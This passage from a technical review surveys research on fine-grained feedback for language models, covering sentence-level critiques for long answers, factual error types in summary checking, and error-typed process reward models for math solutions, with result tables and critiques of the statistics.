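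If an expert had marked the whole answer, every sentence received the same label and reason. One GPT-4 answer about buying a house left out the disadvantages of a mortgage and of paying in cash, so all eight of its sentences were labelled "incomplete". An omission like this doesn't belong to any particular sentence, so labelling every sentence teaches the model to find fault with sentences that may be good.

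The method, called Error-Informed Refinement, then works as follows:

1. The feedback model, a fine-tuned Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, reads a question and an answer divided into numbered sentences. It judges each sentence complete or incomplete and writes a reason for each incomplete one.
2. It does this 20 times. The software keeps the outputs with the most common sequence of verdicts. If 12 of the 20 outputs fault only the second sentence, for example, that sequence gets a consistency score of 0.6.
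3. Among the remaining outputs, the software picks the one whose reasons share the most words with the others.
4. A second model, the chat version of Llama 2 13B, receives the question, the answer and the chosen feedback, and writes a new answer.

The repeated sampling is meant to filter out invented citations. Experts often cited web pages in their reasons, and the feedback model imitated this by inventing citations in about 20% of test cases. An invented citation is unlikely to recur across many samples, so choosing the most consistent output cut the rate to about 10%.

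On 51 test answers, the feedback model picked the same sentences as the expert 37% of the time and a neighbouring sentence 24% of the time. In the other 39% it faulted an unrelated part of the answer. Llama 2 without the extra training matched the expert 24% of the time, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did so 25% of the time.

Experts might not have matched each other very often either. HaluQuestQA's agreement figures cover only preferences, but *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) measured how well six physicians agreed on specific qualities of answers to patients' questions. Rating single sentences instead of whole answers raised agreement on correctness from a kappa of 0.74 to 0.90, but lowered agreement on relevance from 0.71 to 0.32. Agreement on whether an answer warned of risks, the quality closest to completeness, was 0.24 for whole answers and 0.43 or 0.27 for sentences, depending on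 how the researchers combined the ratings. To judge whether a warning is missing, a physician has to work out what the answer should have contained.

Focusing on completeness also suited the answers of 2023 better than it suits those of some newer systems. Hwang and colleagues found that AI research tools strayed off topic more often than they invented facts. A feedback model that can only flag missing detail would not correct that fault.

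### Four kinds of feedback compared

Sachdeva and colleagues tested whether detailed feedback helps by giving the rewriting model four kinds of instructions. With no feedback, the prompt only asked it to improve the answer. Generic feedback asked for a more complete and accurate answer. Learned feedback came from the trained model, and human feedback came from the experts' comments, which existed only for HaluQuestQA. The other two test sets were ASQA and ELI5, an older collection of Reddit explanations.

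The table shows the share of answers in which TIGERScore, the grading model by Jiang and colleagues, found an error. F1 measures how well each rewrite corrected those errors.

| Feedback | HaluQuestQA errors | F1 | ASQA errors | F1 | ELI5 errors | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 19.61% | | 34.81% | | 22.93% | |
| None | 1.31% | 0.97 | 20.85% | 0.70 | 10.05% | 0.80 |
| Generic | 1.31% | 0.97 | 18.67% | 0.74 | 6.06% | 0.87 |
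| Learned | 0.65% | 0.98 | 16.63% | 0.77 | 3.81% | 0.92 |
| Human | 2.61% | 0.94 | | | | |

Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that the learned feedback was better than the experts'. But the HaluQuestQA test has only 51 answers, each rewritten three times. TIGERScore found errors in one of the 153 rewrites with learned feedback, two with generic or no feedback, and four with human feedback. These numbers are too small to rank the methods, and the order changed with other rewriting models. Llama 3 8B did best with generic feedback, and Mistral 7B did best with no feedback.

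The larger test sets provide better evidence. Learned feedback gave the lowest error rate on both ASQA and ELI5 with all three rewriting models, but its advantage varied widely. With Llama 3 on ASQA, the error rate was 10.16% with learned feedback, compared with 20.92% with generic feedback. With Mistral on ELI5, it was 3.02% with learned feedback, compared with 3.22% with no feedback.

Generic feedback comes close to naming an error type without giving a location or reason. It reduced the error rate for both versions of Llama but raised Mistral's from 13.53% to 15.85% on ASQA and slightly on ELI5. Adding verdicts on sentences and written reasons lowered the error rate in all six comparisons. Because the verdicts and reasons always came together, the experiment can't separate the effect of locating an error from that of explaining it.

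Rewriting also introduced errors. The ASQA figures for precision and recall imply that, with learned feedback, about 16% of the answers that TIGERScore had rated error-free contained an error after rewriting. A request for more detail can lead a model to make the detail up. In one published example, the feedback model flagged an answer about the Danube for listing cities without their countries. The rewritten answer grouped the cities by country but added Szeged, Osijek, Bucharest, Chișinău and Odesa, none of which is on the river.

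It is unclear how reliably TIGERScore evaluates long answers. Jiang and colleagues validated it on this task against ratings by GPT-4, not people. The 7-billion-parameter version, which Sachdeva and colleagues used, also found errors in about 15% of reference answers that should have had none. It found errors in far fewer of the HaluQuestQA rewrites, so its scores may reflect the polished style of model-written text as well as the removal of errors.

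### Human judgments of the rewritten answers

Three annotators compared original answers with rewrites based on learned feedback, using about 50 questions from each dataset.

| Dataset | Rewrite more comprehensive | Equally comprehensive | Rewrite preferred overall | Agreement on overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluQuestQA | 100% | 0% | 92% | 0.31 |
| ASQA | 18% | 82% | 60% | 0.02 |
| ELI5 | 62% | 38% | 100% | 0.61 |

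On average, the annotators preferred the rewrite in 84% of comparisons. The preference is clear on two of the three datasets but weak on ASQA, where the 30-to-20 split would often occur by chance (exact sign test, p = 0.20) and the annotators hardly agreed with one another.

However, the annotators never compared these rewrites with ones based on generic or no feedback, so the 84% shows that people liked the rewritten answers, but not that the learned feedback improved them. On ELI5 the annotators preferred every rewrite, even though they found 38% of them no more comprehensive than the original, so they must have preferred some for reasons other than completeness.

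Length may be part of the explanation. In one published example, a 30-word answer about the shape of chairs grew to more than 150 words. Bologna and colleagues found signs that length can affect even judgments of correctness. When physicians rated whole answers, other doctors' short answers scored 0.78 for correctness and GPT-4's longer ones 0.92. When they rated one sentence at a time, the doctors' answers scored 0.99 and GPT-4's 0.98.

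### Improving an answer without training its writer

Error-Informed Refinement improves an answer but doesn't change the weights of the model that wrote it. If GPT-4 leaves out a key point and Llama 2 adds it, GPT-4 will be just as likely to leave it out next time. Because the expert labels trained only the feedback model, every new answer needs 20 rounds of feedback and a rewrite. A policy trained with Fine-Grained RLHF keeps what it has learned and needs no reward model when it answers.

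Sachdeva and colleagues also trained the rewriting model with DPO on about 560 pairs of answers, with the expert's preferred answer as the winner, and then gave it the same learned feedback. TIGERScore found errors in more of its rewrites than the untuned model's on all three datasets, with rates of 4.57% on HaluQuestQA, 22.61% on ASQA and 5.71% on ELI5. Its average penalty on ASQA was lower, at 0.45 compared with 0.51, so it may have corrected some of the more serious errors. The training pairs showed which of two independent answers was better, not how to revise an answer in response to criticism, which may be why they didn't help.

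DPO was more useful for models that answered questions directly. In ten tests with Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, it lowered the share of answers with errors eight times, left it unchanged once and raised it once. The share fell most for Mistral on general ELI5 questions, from 29.97% to 22.77%.

The DPO trials used only overall preferences, so they don't show whether the error labels could improve the model that writes the answers. A developer could test this by fine-tuning that model on the rewritten answers, or by using DPO with each rewrite as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one. Training on revised answers worked well for logic puzzles in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, which gives some reason to expect a gain.

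## Summaries: adding reasons and factual error types to sentence verdicts

The experts who labelled HaluQuestQA had one label, "factuality", for every false statement. Researchers who study summaries divide factual errors further. This is practical because everything in a summary should follow from one source text. They have also tested adding a written reason, a suggested fix or the type of error to the verdict on a sentence. Most of these experiments improve a model that checks or revises summaries, not the model that writes them.

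### Seven types of factual error

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) introduced a list of seven types that later experiments reuse. Oh, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Verify Summary Facts with Fine-Grained LLM Feedback*, used it for FineSumFact, a large dataset of labelled summaries. To see how the types differ, take this short news item:

"Mayor Ana Ruiz said on Tuesday that the city will repair the Elm Street bridge next year. Lena Holm hit the bridge with a truck in March, so the city closed it."

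| Error type | What is wrong | Example in a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Out of context | The source does not contain the information | "The repairs will cost $2 million." |
| Entity | Wrong person, thing or attribute | "The governor said the city will repair the bridge." |
| Predicate | Wrong action or relation | "The city will demolish the bridge." |
| Circumstance | Wrong time, place or similar detail | "A truck hit the bridge in May." |
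| Coreference | A pronoun or other reference points to the wrong thing, or to nothing clear | "Ruiz announced repairs. She hit the bridge in March." |
| Linking | Wrong order or cause between statements | "Holm hit the bridge because the city had closed it." |
| Grammatical | Too garbled to have a meaning | "The bridge will Tuesday the mayor a truck." |

The error type often indicates how to fix the error. An editor can correct "governor" by finding the right person in the source, but must delete the "$2 million" claim because the source has no correct figure to replace it.

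Some errors don't fit the list well. If the mayor had said that the city might repair the bridge, a summary with "will" in place of "might" would have the right people, action and date but the wrong degree of certainty. In *Learning to Refine with Fine-Grained Natural Language Feedback*, Wadhwa, Zhao and colleagues (2024) worked partly with interviews and used a list designed for dialogue. Their list includes opinions stated as facts, wrong tense or degree of certainty, faulty inferences and subtle shifts of meaning, as well as misattributed details, unsupported additions and contradictions.

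Finer error types are also hard to apply consistently. In the existing human-labelled datasets that Oh and colleagues examined, agreement on fine-grained labels had a kappa below 0.5.

### Training a checker with reasons and types

Oh and colleagues therefore used a language model to label FineSumFact. Ten models, ranging from older summarizers such as BART to GPT-4 Turbo, summarized 10,877 documents, including news stories, interviews and medical papers. For each summary sentence, Llama 3 70B then wrote a reason for its judgment and chose one of the seven error types, "other error" or "no error". This produced labels for 102,640 summaries.

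The researchers fine-tuned three versions of the much smaller Llama 3 8B to reproduce the labels. One learned only the verdict on each sentence, and another learned the verdict and the reason. The full version learned the reason and the category, which replaces the verdict because "no error" is one of the options. The table compares all three with the model before fine-tuning and with one trained on human verdicts for 5,853 summaries.

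| Training labels | Balanced accuracy | Correlation for summaries | Correlation for systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.4% | 0.246 | 0.663 |
| Human verdicts | 69.8% | 0.534 | 0.684 |
| Model verdicts | 73.0% | 0.628 | 0.649 |
| Model verdicts and reasons | 71.9% | 0.628 | 0.825 |
| Model reasons and error types | 73.4% | 0.625 | 0.865 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on faulty sentences and the accuracy on correct ones, so a checker that always answers "no error" gets 50%. The correlations measure how closely the checker's scores for summaries and its ranking of the systems that wrote them follow human judgments.

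Reasons and types made little difference to accuracy. Adding reasons lowered it by 1.1 points and adding types raised it by 1.5. Oh and colleagues also trained the full version on different amounts of data, and it scored 71.6% with a quarter of the labels, 69.4% with half and 73.4% with all of them. Doubling the data should not make a checker worse, so the 2.2-point drop is probably random variation, and the smaller changes from adding reasons and types could be too.

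Adding reasons had a larger effect on the ranking of systems, raising the correlation from 0.649 to 0.825. This may be a real improvement even though the correlation for single summaries did not change. A checker can make as many mistakes as before but rank systems better if its mistakes no longer favour particular systems. The further rise to 0.865 with error types is less convincing, because the full version reached 0.902 with only half the data.

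The model trained only on Llama 3 70B's verdicts scored 3.2 points higher than the one trained on human verdicts, and adding reasons and error types raised the score by only another 0.4 points. The amount of data probably mattered more, since Llama 3 70B had labelled about 17 times as many summaries as people had.

Training did improve the checker's ability to name errors. Its average accuracy over the seven types rose from 14.3%, the level of random guessing, to 27.8%, so an editor relying on its labels would still often look for the wrong kind of mistake. Accuracy reached 52.5% for entity errors and 40.5% for predicate errors but fell from 18.2% to zero for coreference errors, which were rare in the training data.

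The experiment tests what helps a checker. No summarizer learned from the labels, so the results don't show whether reasons or error types would help a model write more accurate summaries.

### Locating an error or explaining it

Wadhwa and colleagues tested how well feedback helps a model revise a summary. Their method has three steps:

1. **Detect.** MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, compares each sentence with the source. If every sentence passes, the summary stays as it is.
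2. **Critique.** For each sentence that fails, a critique model quotes the faulty span, explains what is wrong and suggests a replacement.
3. **Refine.** Another model receives the source, the summary and all the critiques, and corrects the errors with as few changes as possible.

Some of the summaries covered broadcast interviews in about 50 words, and others were longer and covered documents from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Llama 2 7B wrote the 2,416 summaries in the training set, and about half of them had errors. GPT-4 critiqued and corrected the faulty ones, and the researchers used its critiques and corrections to fine-tune Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B as critique and refining models. They tested the method on another 272 UltraChat summaries by Llama 2 and on 267 interview summaries from TofuEval, an existing dataset in which people had marked the faulty sentences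 and explained the errors.

According to one of the TofuEval summaries, NASA's Curiosity rover would "study the planet's geology and climate". This is true, but the trained critique model correctly flagged it as an error because the transcript did not give the purpose of the mission. The model's suggested replacement, "touch down on Mars on August 6th", was poor because the summary had already described the landing.

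The small models needed the separate detector. When Wadhwa and colleagues trained the critique model to find errors as well as explain them, it answered "no error" for 99% of the interview sentences that people had marked as faulty. With MiniCheck detecting errors first, its critiques described the same error as the human annotators in 58% of cases and a different error in 6%. The other 36% got no critique. But GPT-4 matched the human explanations more often without MiniCheck (76%) than with it (61%), because it could also find errors that MiniCheck missed.

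MiniCheck also flagged correct sentences. Only 54% of the interview sentences it flagged were faulty, according to the human labels. The critique model is likely to invent an error in a correct sentence, because it was trained only on faulty sentences and its instructions are written for sentences that contain an error.

To test the value of detailed critiques, the researchers trained another version of the critique model to give only the location of each error. An ordinary Llama 3 8B then revised the summaries using either the detailed critiques or the locations alone.

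| Summaries | Feedback | Gain in AlignScore | Gain in GPT-4 score | Revisions rated better than the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Location only | 0.08 | 0.19 | 13% |
| Interviews | Location, reason and fix | 0.10 | 0.39 | 16% |
| UltraChat | Location only | 0.05 | 0.04 | 8% |
| UltraChat | Location, reason and fix | 0.08 | 0.19 | 18% |

AlignScore automatically measures agreement with the source on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and supplied the ratings in the last column. Detailed critiques did better in all six comparisons. The differences were statistically significant for both GPT-4 measures on interviews and for the share of better revisions on UltraChat.

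All three significant results depend on judgements by GPT-4, which also wrote the critiques used in training and may have favoured revisions that followed its own style of criticism. AlignScore, which doesn't have this problem, showed smaller gains that were not significant. The advantage also depended on the refining model. When Wadhwa and colleagues gave the detailed critiques to their fine-tuned version of Llama 3, the GPT-4 score on UltraChat rose by only 0.04, the same gain as an ordinary Llama 3 achieved with location alone.

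The reason and the suggested replacement always appeared together, so either one could have produced the improvement. The refining model could have copied the replacement into the summary without using the reason.

### Reasons and fixes in meeting summaries

In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) varied these details separately. They collected 200 meeting summaries, 169 of them with errors, and had people label nine error types. The types go beyond accuracy to include omission, repetition, irrelevance and poor structure, while "hallucination" covers all false or invented content.

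Nine copies of GPT-4 Turbo each checked summaries for one error type. On average, they correctly judged whether a summary contained the error in nearly 90% of cases, but the figure for hallucination was only 72%. Another copy then used the feedback to revise the faulty summaries. In its shortest form, the feedback consisted of the error type and a brief note on where and why the error occurred. Longer forms added a step-by-step explanation, a suggested correction or both. GPT-4 ranked the results, and a lower average rank is better.

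| Summary | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Original | 6.75 |
| Revised with error type and short note | 5.44 |
| Revised with detailed explanation added | 3.75 |
| Revised with correction added | 3.79 |
| Revised with both added | 4.11 |
| Written by a person | 4.04 |

A detailed explanation and a correction helped about equally, and giving both was slightly worse than giving either alone. Kirstein and colleagues found that the two sometimes contradicted each other, which could add false information to the revised summary, and that they overlapped, which led to repetition. Perhaps either the reason or the fix alone would also have produced most of the gain in the MiniCheck experiment.

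Naming the error type with a short note was not especially effective. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the meeting transcript and asked it only to improve the summary, the results had an average rank of 4.82, better than the 5.44 for the shortest feedback. The comparison is uneven because GPT-4 was not given the transcript with the shortest feedback.

Small differences between these ranks are unreliable. The researchers compared 20 versions of each summary. Ranking all 20 together would give an average rank of 10.5, but the published ranks average about 5. GPT-4 apparently ranked smaller groups, so a version's average rank may depend partly on which others were in its group. The grouping is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the shortest feedback and the more detailed versions, because that gap is large.

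### Whether the type adds to a written reason

Of these three experiments, only FineSumFact compares a reason alone with a reason and an error type. Adding the type raised accuracy by 1.5 points, too little to rule out chance. Kirstein and colleagues named the type in every version of their feedback, so they could not measure its effect. Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 name a type for each error when it wrote the training critiques. Their detailed critiques worked even though the text that the critique model learned to produce omitted the type.

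A type might add so little because the written reason is already more specific. Anyone who reads "the article gives March, not May" knows that the date is wrong, which the label "circumstance error" doesn't specify. A type label should be more useful when there is no written reason.

Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025) tested that situation in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, revise one-sentence news summaries after it was given or predicted an error's location, its type or both. The types were the seven from FRANK. They scored the revisions with QAFactEval, which generates questions from the summary and checks whether the source supports the answers. Higher scores are better, and revision without any labels scored 2.549.

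| Label given before revision | Predicted by Mixtral | Supplied by people |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 2.707 | 2.754 |
| Type | 2.456 | 2.767 |
| Location and type | 2.553 | 2.686 |

Human labels for the error type helped as much as human labels for the location, but giving both helped no more than giving either one alone. Mixtral's revisions were slightly worse with types it had predicted itself than with no label. When a human type label was added to a known location, one of two other accuracy measures rose from 0.212 to 0.267 and the other fell from 0.880 to 0.867.

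Lee and colleagues also found that naming the type improved revisions when Mixtral correctly identified an entity, predicate or out-of-context error. However, they selected the summaries in which the prompt asking for a type had already succeeded, which favors that prompt over the one asking only for a location.

A correct error type can be a useful hint, but it probably adds little to a revision when the model already has a clear reason. It may still help in producing that reason. Wadhwa and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to name the type before the explanation when it wrote the training critiques. This may have made the explanations more precise, but they did not test it. Error types can also be used to divide work between models. *Generating Grounded Responses to Counter Misinformation via Learning Efficient Fine-Grained Critiques* (2025) trains separate critique models for numbers, named entities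 and topics, and passes their comments to a writing model whose weights do not change.

### Training the summarizer

Like the refinement of long answers, these revisions don't make the model that wrote the original text less likely to repeat its mistakes. Song, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, trained the summarizer on preferences derived from judgments of individual sentences. They had Llama 3 70B evaluate about 125,000 summaries by 13 models and used its scores to choose pairs for DPO. For each way of scoring, they trained Llama 3 8B on 92,000 pairs.

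The simplest method gave each summary one overall grade from 1 to 5. Another gave separate grades for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. The most detailed method measured the share of sentences without factual errors, the share of key facts the summary covered, and the share of sentences that contained a key fact. The table shows the average score of the trained model's summaries across the three qualities, from 0 to 1.

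| Scores used to choose pairs | Automatic evaluation | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| One overall grade | 0.662 | 0.820 |
| Three separate grades | 0.662 | 0.819 |
| Counts of sentences and key facts | 0.735 | 0.879 |

Separating the three qualities made no difference when the scores were rough grades. Counting sentences and key facts clearly improved the results, and the trained model also did better than the untrained Llama 3 70B, which people scored at 0.801. The automatic evaluation used the same method as the most detailed training scores, so the human result is better evidence, though it covers only 70 documents per model.

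The counts helped because they produced better training pairs. When Llama 3 70B gave three separate grades, it rated almost every summary by a modern language model highly, and 81% of the rejected summaries came from three older models. A model trained on these pairs with DPO could learn mainly to avoid the older models' style. With counts, the older models' share of the rejected summaries fell to 31%, so more pairs contrasted a good modern summary with a flawed one.

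But the summarizer's training data did not mark which sentences had failed. The method combined the sentence judgments into one score per summary and used the scores to choose between two summaries, and DPO then penalized the whole rejected summary. The experiment shows that detailed judgments make better preference pairs. It does not test whether locations, reasons or error types help when the summarizer is trained on them directly.

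Song and colleagues also trained on one quality at a time and found the same conflict between qualities as Fine-Grained RLHF. On the automatic evaluation, training for conciseness alone raised the conciseness score from 0.450 to 0.892 but lowered completeness from 0.583 to 0.493. PPO with a single reward model trained on the combined scores averaged 0.619, which was worse than the model without preference training. They suggest that their reward model could not judge summaries accurately enough.

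In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) try to make preference pairs more precise. They combine several unreliable measures of accuracy and discard the pairs on which the measures strongly disagree. They also generate pairs with similar wording so that the model can learn from small factual differences, much as it could from an answer and its corrected version.

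## Mathematics: separating calculation errors from inconsistencies

In summarization, adding the error type to a written reason made too small a difference to rule out chance. PathFinder-PRM, a model that checks mathematical solutions, allows a more direct test. Its developers trained one version with two error types and another with both merged into a single "error" label. Merging them barely changed the score on one benchmark but lowered it by 2.5 points on another.

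### Scoring each step of a solution

Language models usually solve a mathematics problem in steps. An outcome reward model scores only the final answer, while a process reward model scores every step, given the problem and the steps before it, much as Fine-Grained RLHF scores each sentence of an answer. A process reward model can identify the step where a solution goes wrong and detect a mistake in a solution that happens to end with the right answer. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to pick the next step while a model is still writing, or to reward the model in reinforcement learning.

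Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, point out that having people label single steps is very expensive. One of the main sources of these labels is PRM800K, which contains more than 800,000 of them. Each label marks a step as wrong, correct and useful, or correct but not the best way forward. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, add that the annotators stopped at the first wrong step, so the rest of the solution has no labels.

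A single score can hide several different faults. Suppose a school has 200 pencils and gives 12 to each of 14 pupils, and the question is how many are left. The first step correctly finds that the pupils get 168 pencils. The table shows four possible second steps.

| Second step | Mathematics | Consistency | Correct and useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "200 − 168 = 32 pencils are left." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
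| "200 − 168 = 42 pencils are left." | No | Yes | No |
| "250 − 168 = 82 pencils are left." | Yes | No | No |
| "Each pupil gets 12 pencils." | Yes | Yes | No |

A process reward model trained only on the last column gets the same label, "no," for a wrong subtraction, a number that contradicts the question, and a true statement that does not advance the solution.

### Detecting errors before scoring the step

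Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, built PathFinder-PRM to separate these judgments. It looks for two types of error:

- **Mathematical errors** are mistakes in arithmetic or algebra, wrongly applied formulas and invalid implications.
- **Consistency errors** are conflicts with the question, with earlier steps or with conditions the solution has already established.

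PathFinder-PRM is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's mathematics model with about 7 billion parameters. It processes each step twice. In the first pass, the input ends with two blanks, one for mathematics and one for consistency, and the model fills each with a plus or a minus. It fills both at once so that one label can't influence the other. In the second pass, the input contains those two labels and a third blank for correctness. The reward for the step is the probability of a plus in that blank.

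For a problem $Q$, earlier steps $s_{<t}$ and current step $s_t$, the two passes are

$$(M_t, C_t) = f(Q, s_{<t}, s_t), \qquad R_t = f(Q, s_{<t}, s_t, M_t, C_t)$$

where $M_t$ and $C_t$ are the two labels, $R_t$ is the reward and $f$ is the same model both times. The second pass receives the labels but not the model's confidence in them. An error that the first pass considered 51% likely therefore enters the second pass in the same form as one it considered 99% likely.

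### Where the error types came from

The training data contains about 400,000 samples, of which 345,000 come from PRM800K. Human verdicts determined all three labels for the correct steps. A useful step got three pluses, and a correct but less useful one got a minus only for correctness. The verdict on a wrong step doesn't identify the kind of error, so Pala and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, choose the labels. They discarded the sample if that model found nothing wrong.

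The other 55,000 samples come from solutions by Mistral-7B, a weaker model. The original verdict on each step was an automatic estimate, based on how often solutions continued from that step reached the right answer. The DeepSeek model labelled these steps too, and Pala and colleagues kept only the samples where it agreed with the estimate about whether the step was good.

This filter checks whether a step is faulty but not whether the error type is correct. If the DeepSeek model labeled a wrong subtraction as a consistency error, the sample would stay in the data. It could also stay if the model judged the step merely inefficient. The model also had instructions to assign each faulty step to a single category where possible, and to use several only for serious errors, so the labels may understate how often the two types occur together.

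The third label is also unclear. The correctness label is supposed to be negative for any step with an error, but the instructions were to judge whether the step was "an efficient next step". Pala and colleagues don't explain how they turned those judgments into correctness labels.

### Merging the two types

The main test of error types uses a benchmark that Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, made from correct PRM800K solutions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions to introduce particular faults, which gave 6,216 problems with 83,456 labelled steps. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and accepted more than 92% of the changes. The benchmark has nine categories in three groups:

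| Group | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Notice redundant steps and circular reasoning |
| Soundness | Notice steps that contradict known facts or other steps, borrow a rule that doesn't apply, or state something false with great confidence |
| Sensitivity | Notice missing conditions and subtly altered statements, and accept different correct solutions to one problem |

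The reward model only has to separate faulty steps from good ones, without naming the category. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark that adopts the same score, defines it as

$$\text{PRMScore} = \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{err}} + \tfrac{1}{2}F1_{\text{cor}}$$

The first F1 measures how well the model identifies faulty steps and the second how well it identifies correct ones. On average, about 2 of the 13 steps in a solution are faulty, so a model that accepted every step would score roughly 46. People scored 83.8.

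Pala and colleagues compared the full model with two reduced versions. The merged version keeps both passes, but the first predicts only whether the step contains an error of either type. The single-pass version has no error labels and learns to score steps directly from the correctness labels.

| Version | Simplicity | Soundness | Sensitivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, two passes | 58.9 | 70.8 | 76.9 | 67.7 |
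| One merged error label, two passes | 56.9 | 71.5 | 76.4 | 67.3 |
| No error label, one pass | 62.1 | 65.7 | 74.9 | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement came from asking about errors in a first pass, which raised the score by 2.4 points with one general error label. Dividing that label into two types added only 0.4. Pala and colleagues report one result per version, so we can't tell how much the score would vary if they repeated the training. When they increased the Mistral samples to about 200,000, the score fell by 0.3, which suggests that a difference of 0.4 is too small to mean much.

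The types also didn't help where they should have helped most. The merged version did better in all four soundness categories. Its largest lead, 70.0 to 68.7, was on steps that contradict other steps, the fault that the consistency label describes. The full model's advantage in simplicity came almost entirely from circular reasoning, where it scored 65.8 to the merged version's 62.0. The labelling instructions placed circular reasoning under efficiency, so neither error type was meant to cover it.

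The single-pass version did best on simplicity and worst on soundness. It learned only from the correctness label, which is negative for a redundant step even if the step is true. The two-pass versions first label such a step free of errors, so they may then score it too high.

The full model also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the strongest earlier model of its size, which scored 65.5 after training on about 1.5 million samples. But PathFinder-PRM may have had an advantage, because its labelling instructions mentioned several of the faults that PRMBench tests, including circular logic, missing assumptions and confident false statements. Training on other data has since raised the Qwen model's score by a similar amount, to 67.2 in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) and 67.5 in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026). A newer model in *GPRM* (2026) scores 72.9.

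### Finding the first error and guiding a solution

Two other tests were more favourable to error types. ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, and a reward model must find that step or confirm there is none. In guided search, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes a solution while the reward model picks the best of eight candidates for each step. The guided-search figures are the average percentage of problems solved across six problem sets.

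| Version | ProcessBench F1 | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Two error types, two passes | 69.5 | 48.25 |
| One merged error label, two passes | 67.0 | 45.45 |
| No error label, one pass | 67.6 | 45.52 |

Here a general error label brought no improvement, and the whole gain came from dividing it into types. The full model beat the merged version on all four parts of ProcessBench, by 1.5 to 3.6 points. This is the best evidence that the types were useful.

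Separate labels may help models find the first error because models locate some types of error less accurately than others. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models flagged misunderstandings of the question much later than they occurred, but found no such pattern for calculation errors. A separate consistency label might make a model compare each step with the question sooner, but Pala and colleagues did not test this explanation.

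The benefit also depended on the training data. With PRM800K alone, the version with two types and two passes scored only 0.3 points higher than the single-pass version on ProcessBench and 0.6 higher on PRMBench. The gains were larger after Pala and colleagues added the Mistral samples. They did not train a merged version without those samples, so it is unclear whether the types would have made any difference on human-checked steps alone.

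In guided search, the full model's 2.8-point advantage over the merged version came almost entirely from two small sets of competition problems. The full model solved 6 of the 30 problems in AIME24 and 25 of the 40 in AMC23, while the merged version solved 4 and 21. On the other four sets, gains and losses almost cancelled out. Six extra problems are too few to show that separating the error types improves the search.

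PathFinder-PRM's lead over Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, 48.25 to 46.8, is even less reliable. It depends on one set, College MATH, where PathFinder-PRM scored 55.0 and Qwen 39.0. Without that set, Qwen leads 48.3 to 46.9. Pala and colleagues took the Qwen result from *R-PRM* (2025). Every version of PathFinder-PRM scored at least 53.5 on College MATH, even without error types, while none of the nine models quoted for comparison scored above 41.0, so the two groups of results may come from different test conditions. Taking the most common answer from eight solutions, which requires no reward model, averaged 48.0 across all six sets.

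Pala and colleagues did not use PathFinder-PRM's scores to train the model that writes the solutions.

### A longer list of error types

Two types make a very short list. Li, Luo and Du (2024), in *FG-PRM*, used six: contradictions of the question, contradictions of earlier steps, ignored instructions, calculation errors, false facts and invented facts. They had Llama 3 70B insert errors of a chosen type into correct solutions, so the intended type of each error was known from the start. They then trained reward models to choose the best of 64 solutions to a problem. These are the results for reward models based on Longformer, the same small model that Wu and colleagues used:

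| Reward model | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| One model, correct or wrong | 89% | 54% |
| One model, six error types or no error | 90% | 54% |
| Six models, one for each error type | 94% | 57% |

Teaching a single model to name the error types hardly helped. Training six models, one for each type, did help, but six models have an advantage even without types, because combining their scores can average out their mistakes. A fair comparison would need six models trained only on correct-or-wrong labels. Li, Luo and Du attribute the single model's weaker results to a tendency to answer "no error", since each error type is rare in the training data.

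In versions based on Llama 3 8B, removing any one of the six models lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Removing the model for calculation errors caused the largest drop. Each benchmark had only 100 test problems, so the smaller drops amount to one or two problems.

### Other uses of error types

Some later work uses error types to create training examples. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (Chi and Wang, 2026) starts with a correct logical proof, inserts a chosen type of error at a chosen step, and recomputes the later steps. A symbolic prover checks that the false step doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The reward model learns where the solution first goes wrong, and the error type only controls which mistakes appear in the data.

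This training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy at choosing among eight solutions to logic problems from 52.8% to 59.1%. The skill carried over only weakly to mathematics, where the model's ProcessBench score rose from 4.1 to 19.2, still far below PathFinder-PRM's 69.5. However, PathFinder-PRM started from a specialized mathematics model.

*BioPRM* (2026) does name the type of error, but in laboratory protocols. Its F1 ranges from 60.0 for errors about the state of a material or experiment to 84.6 for wrong actions. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) uses error types only after training, to compare the mistakes that small models trained on different rewards still make.

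Other new process reward models don't use error types. Jia and colleagues learn step scores from final answers alone. Gan and colleagues predict whether a step breaks a valid solution or repairs an earlier error, which matters for newer models that often correct themselves. Using a fifth of PRM800K and a larger number of final-answer labels, their method outperformed Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by an average of 5.6% in a search over possible solutions and 2.1% in reinforcement learning.

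## Liked and disliked passages turned into step-by-step edits

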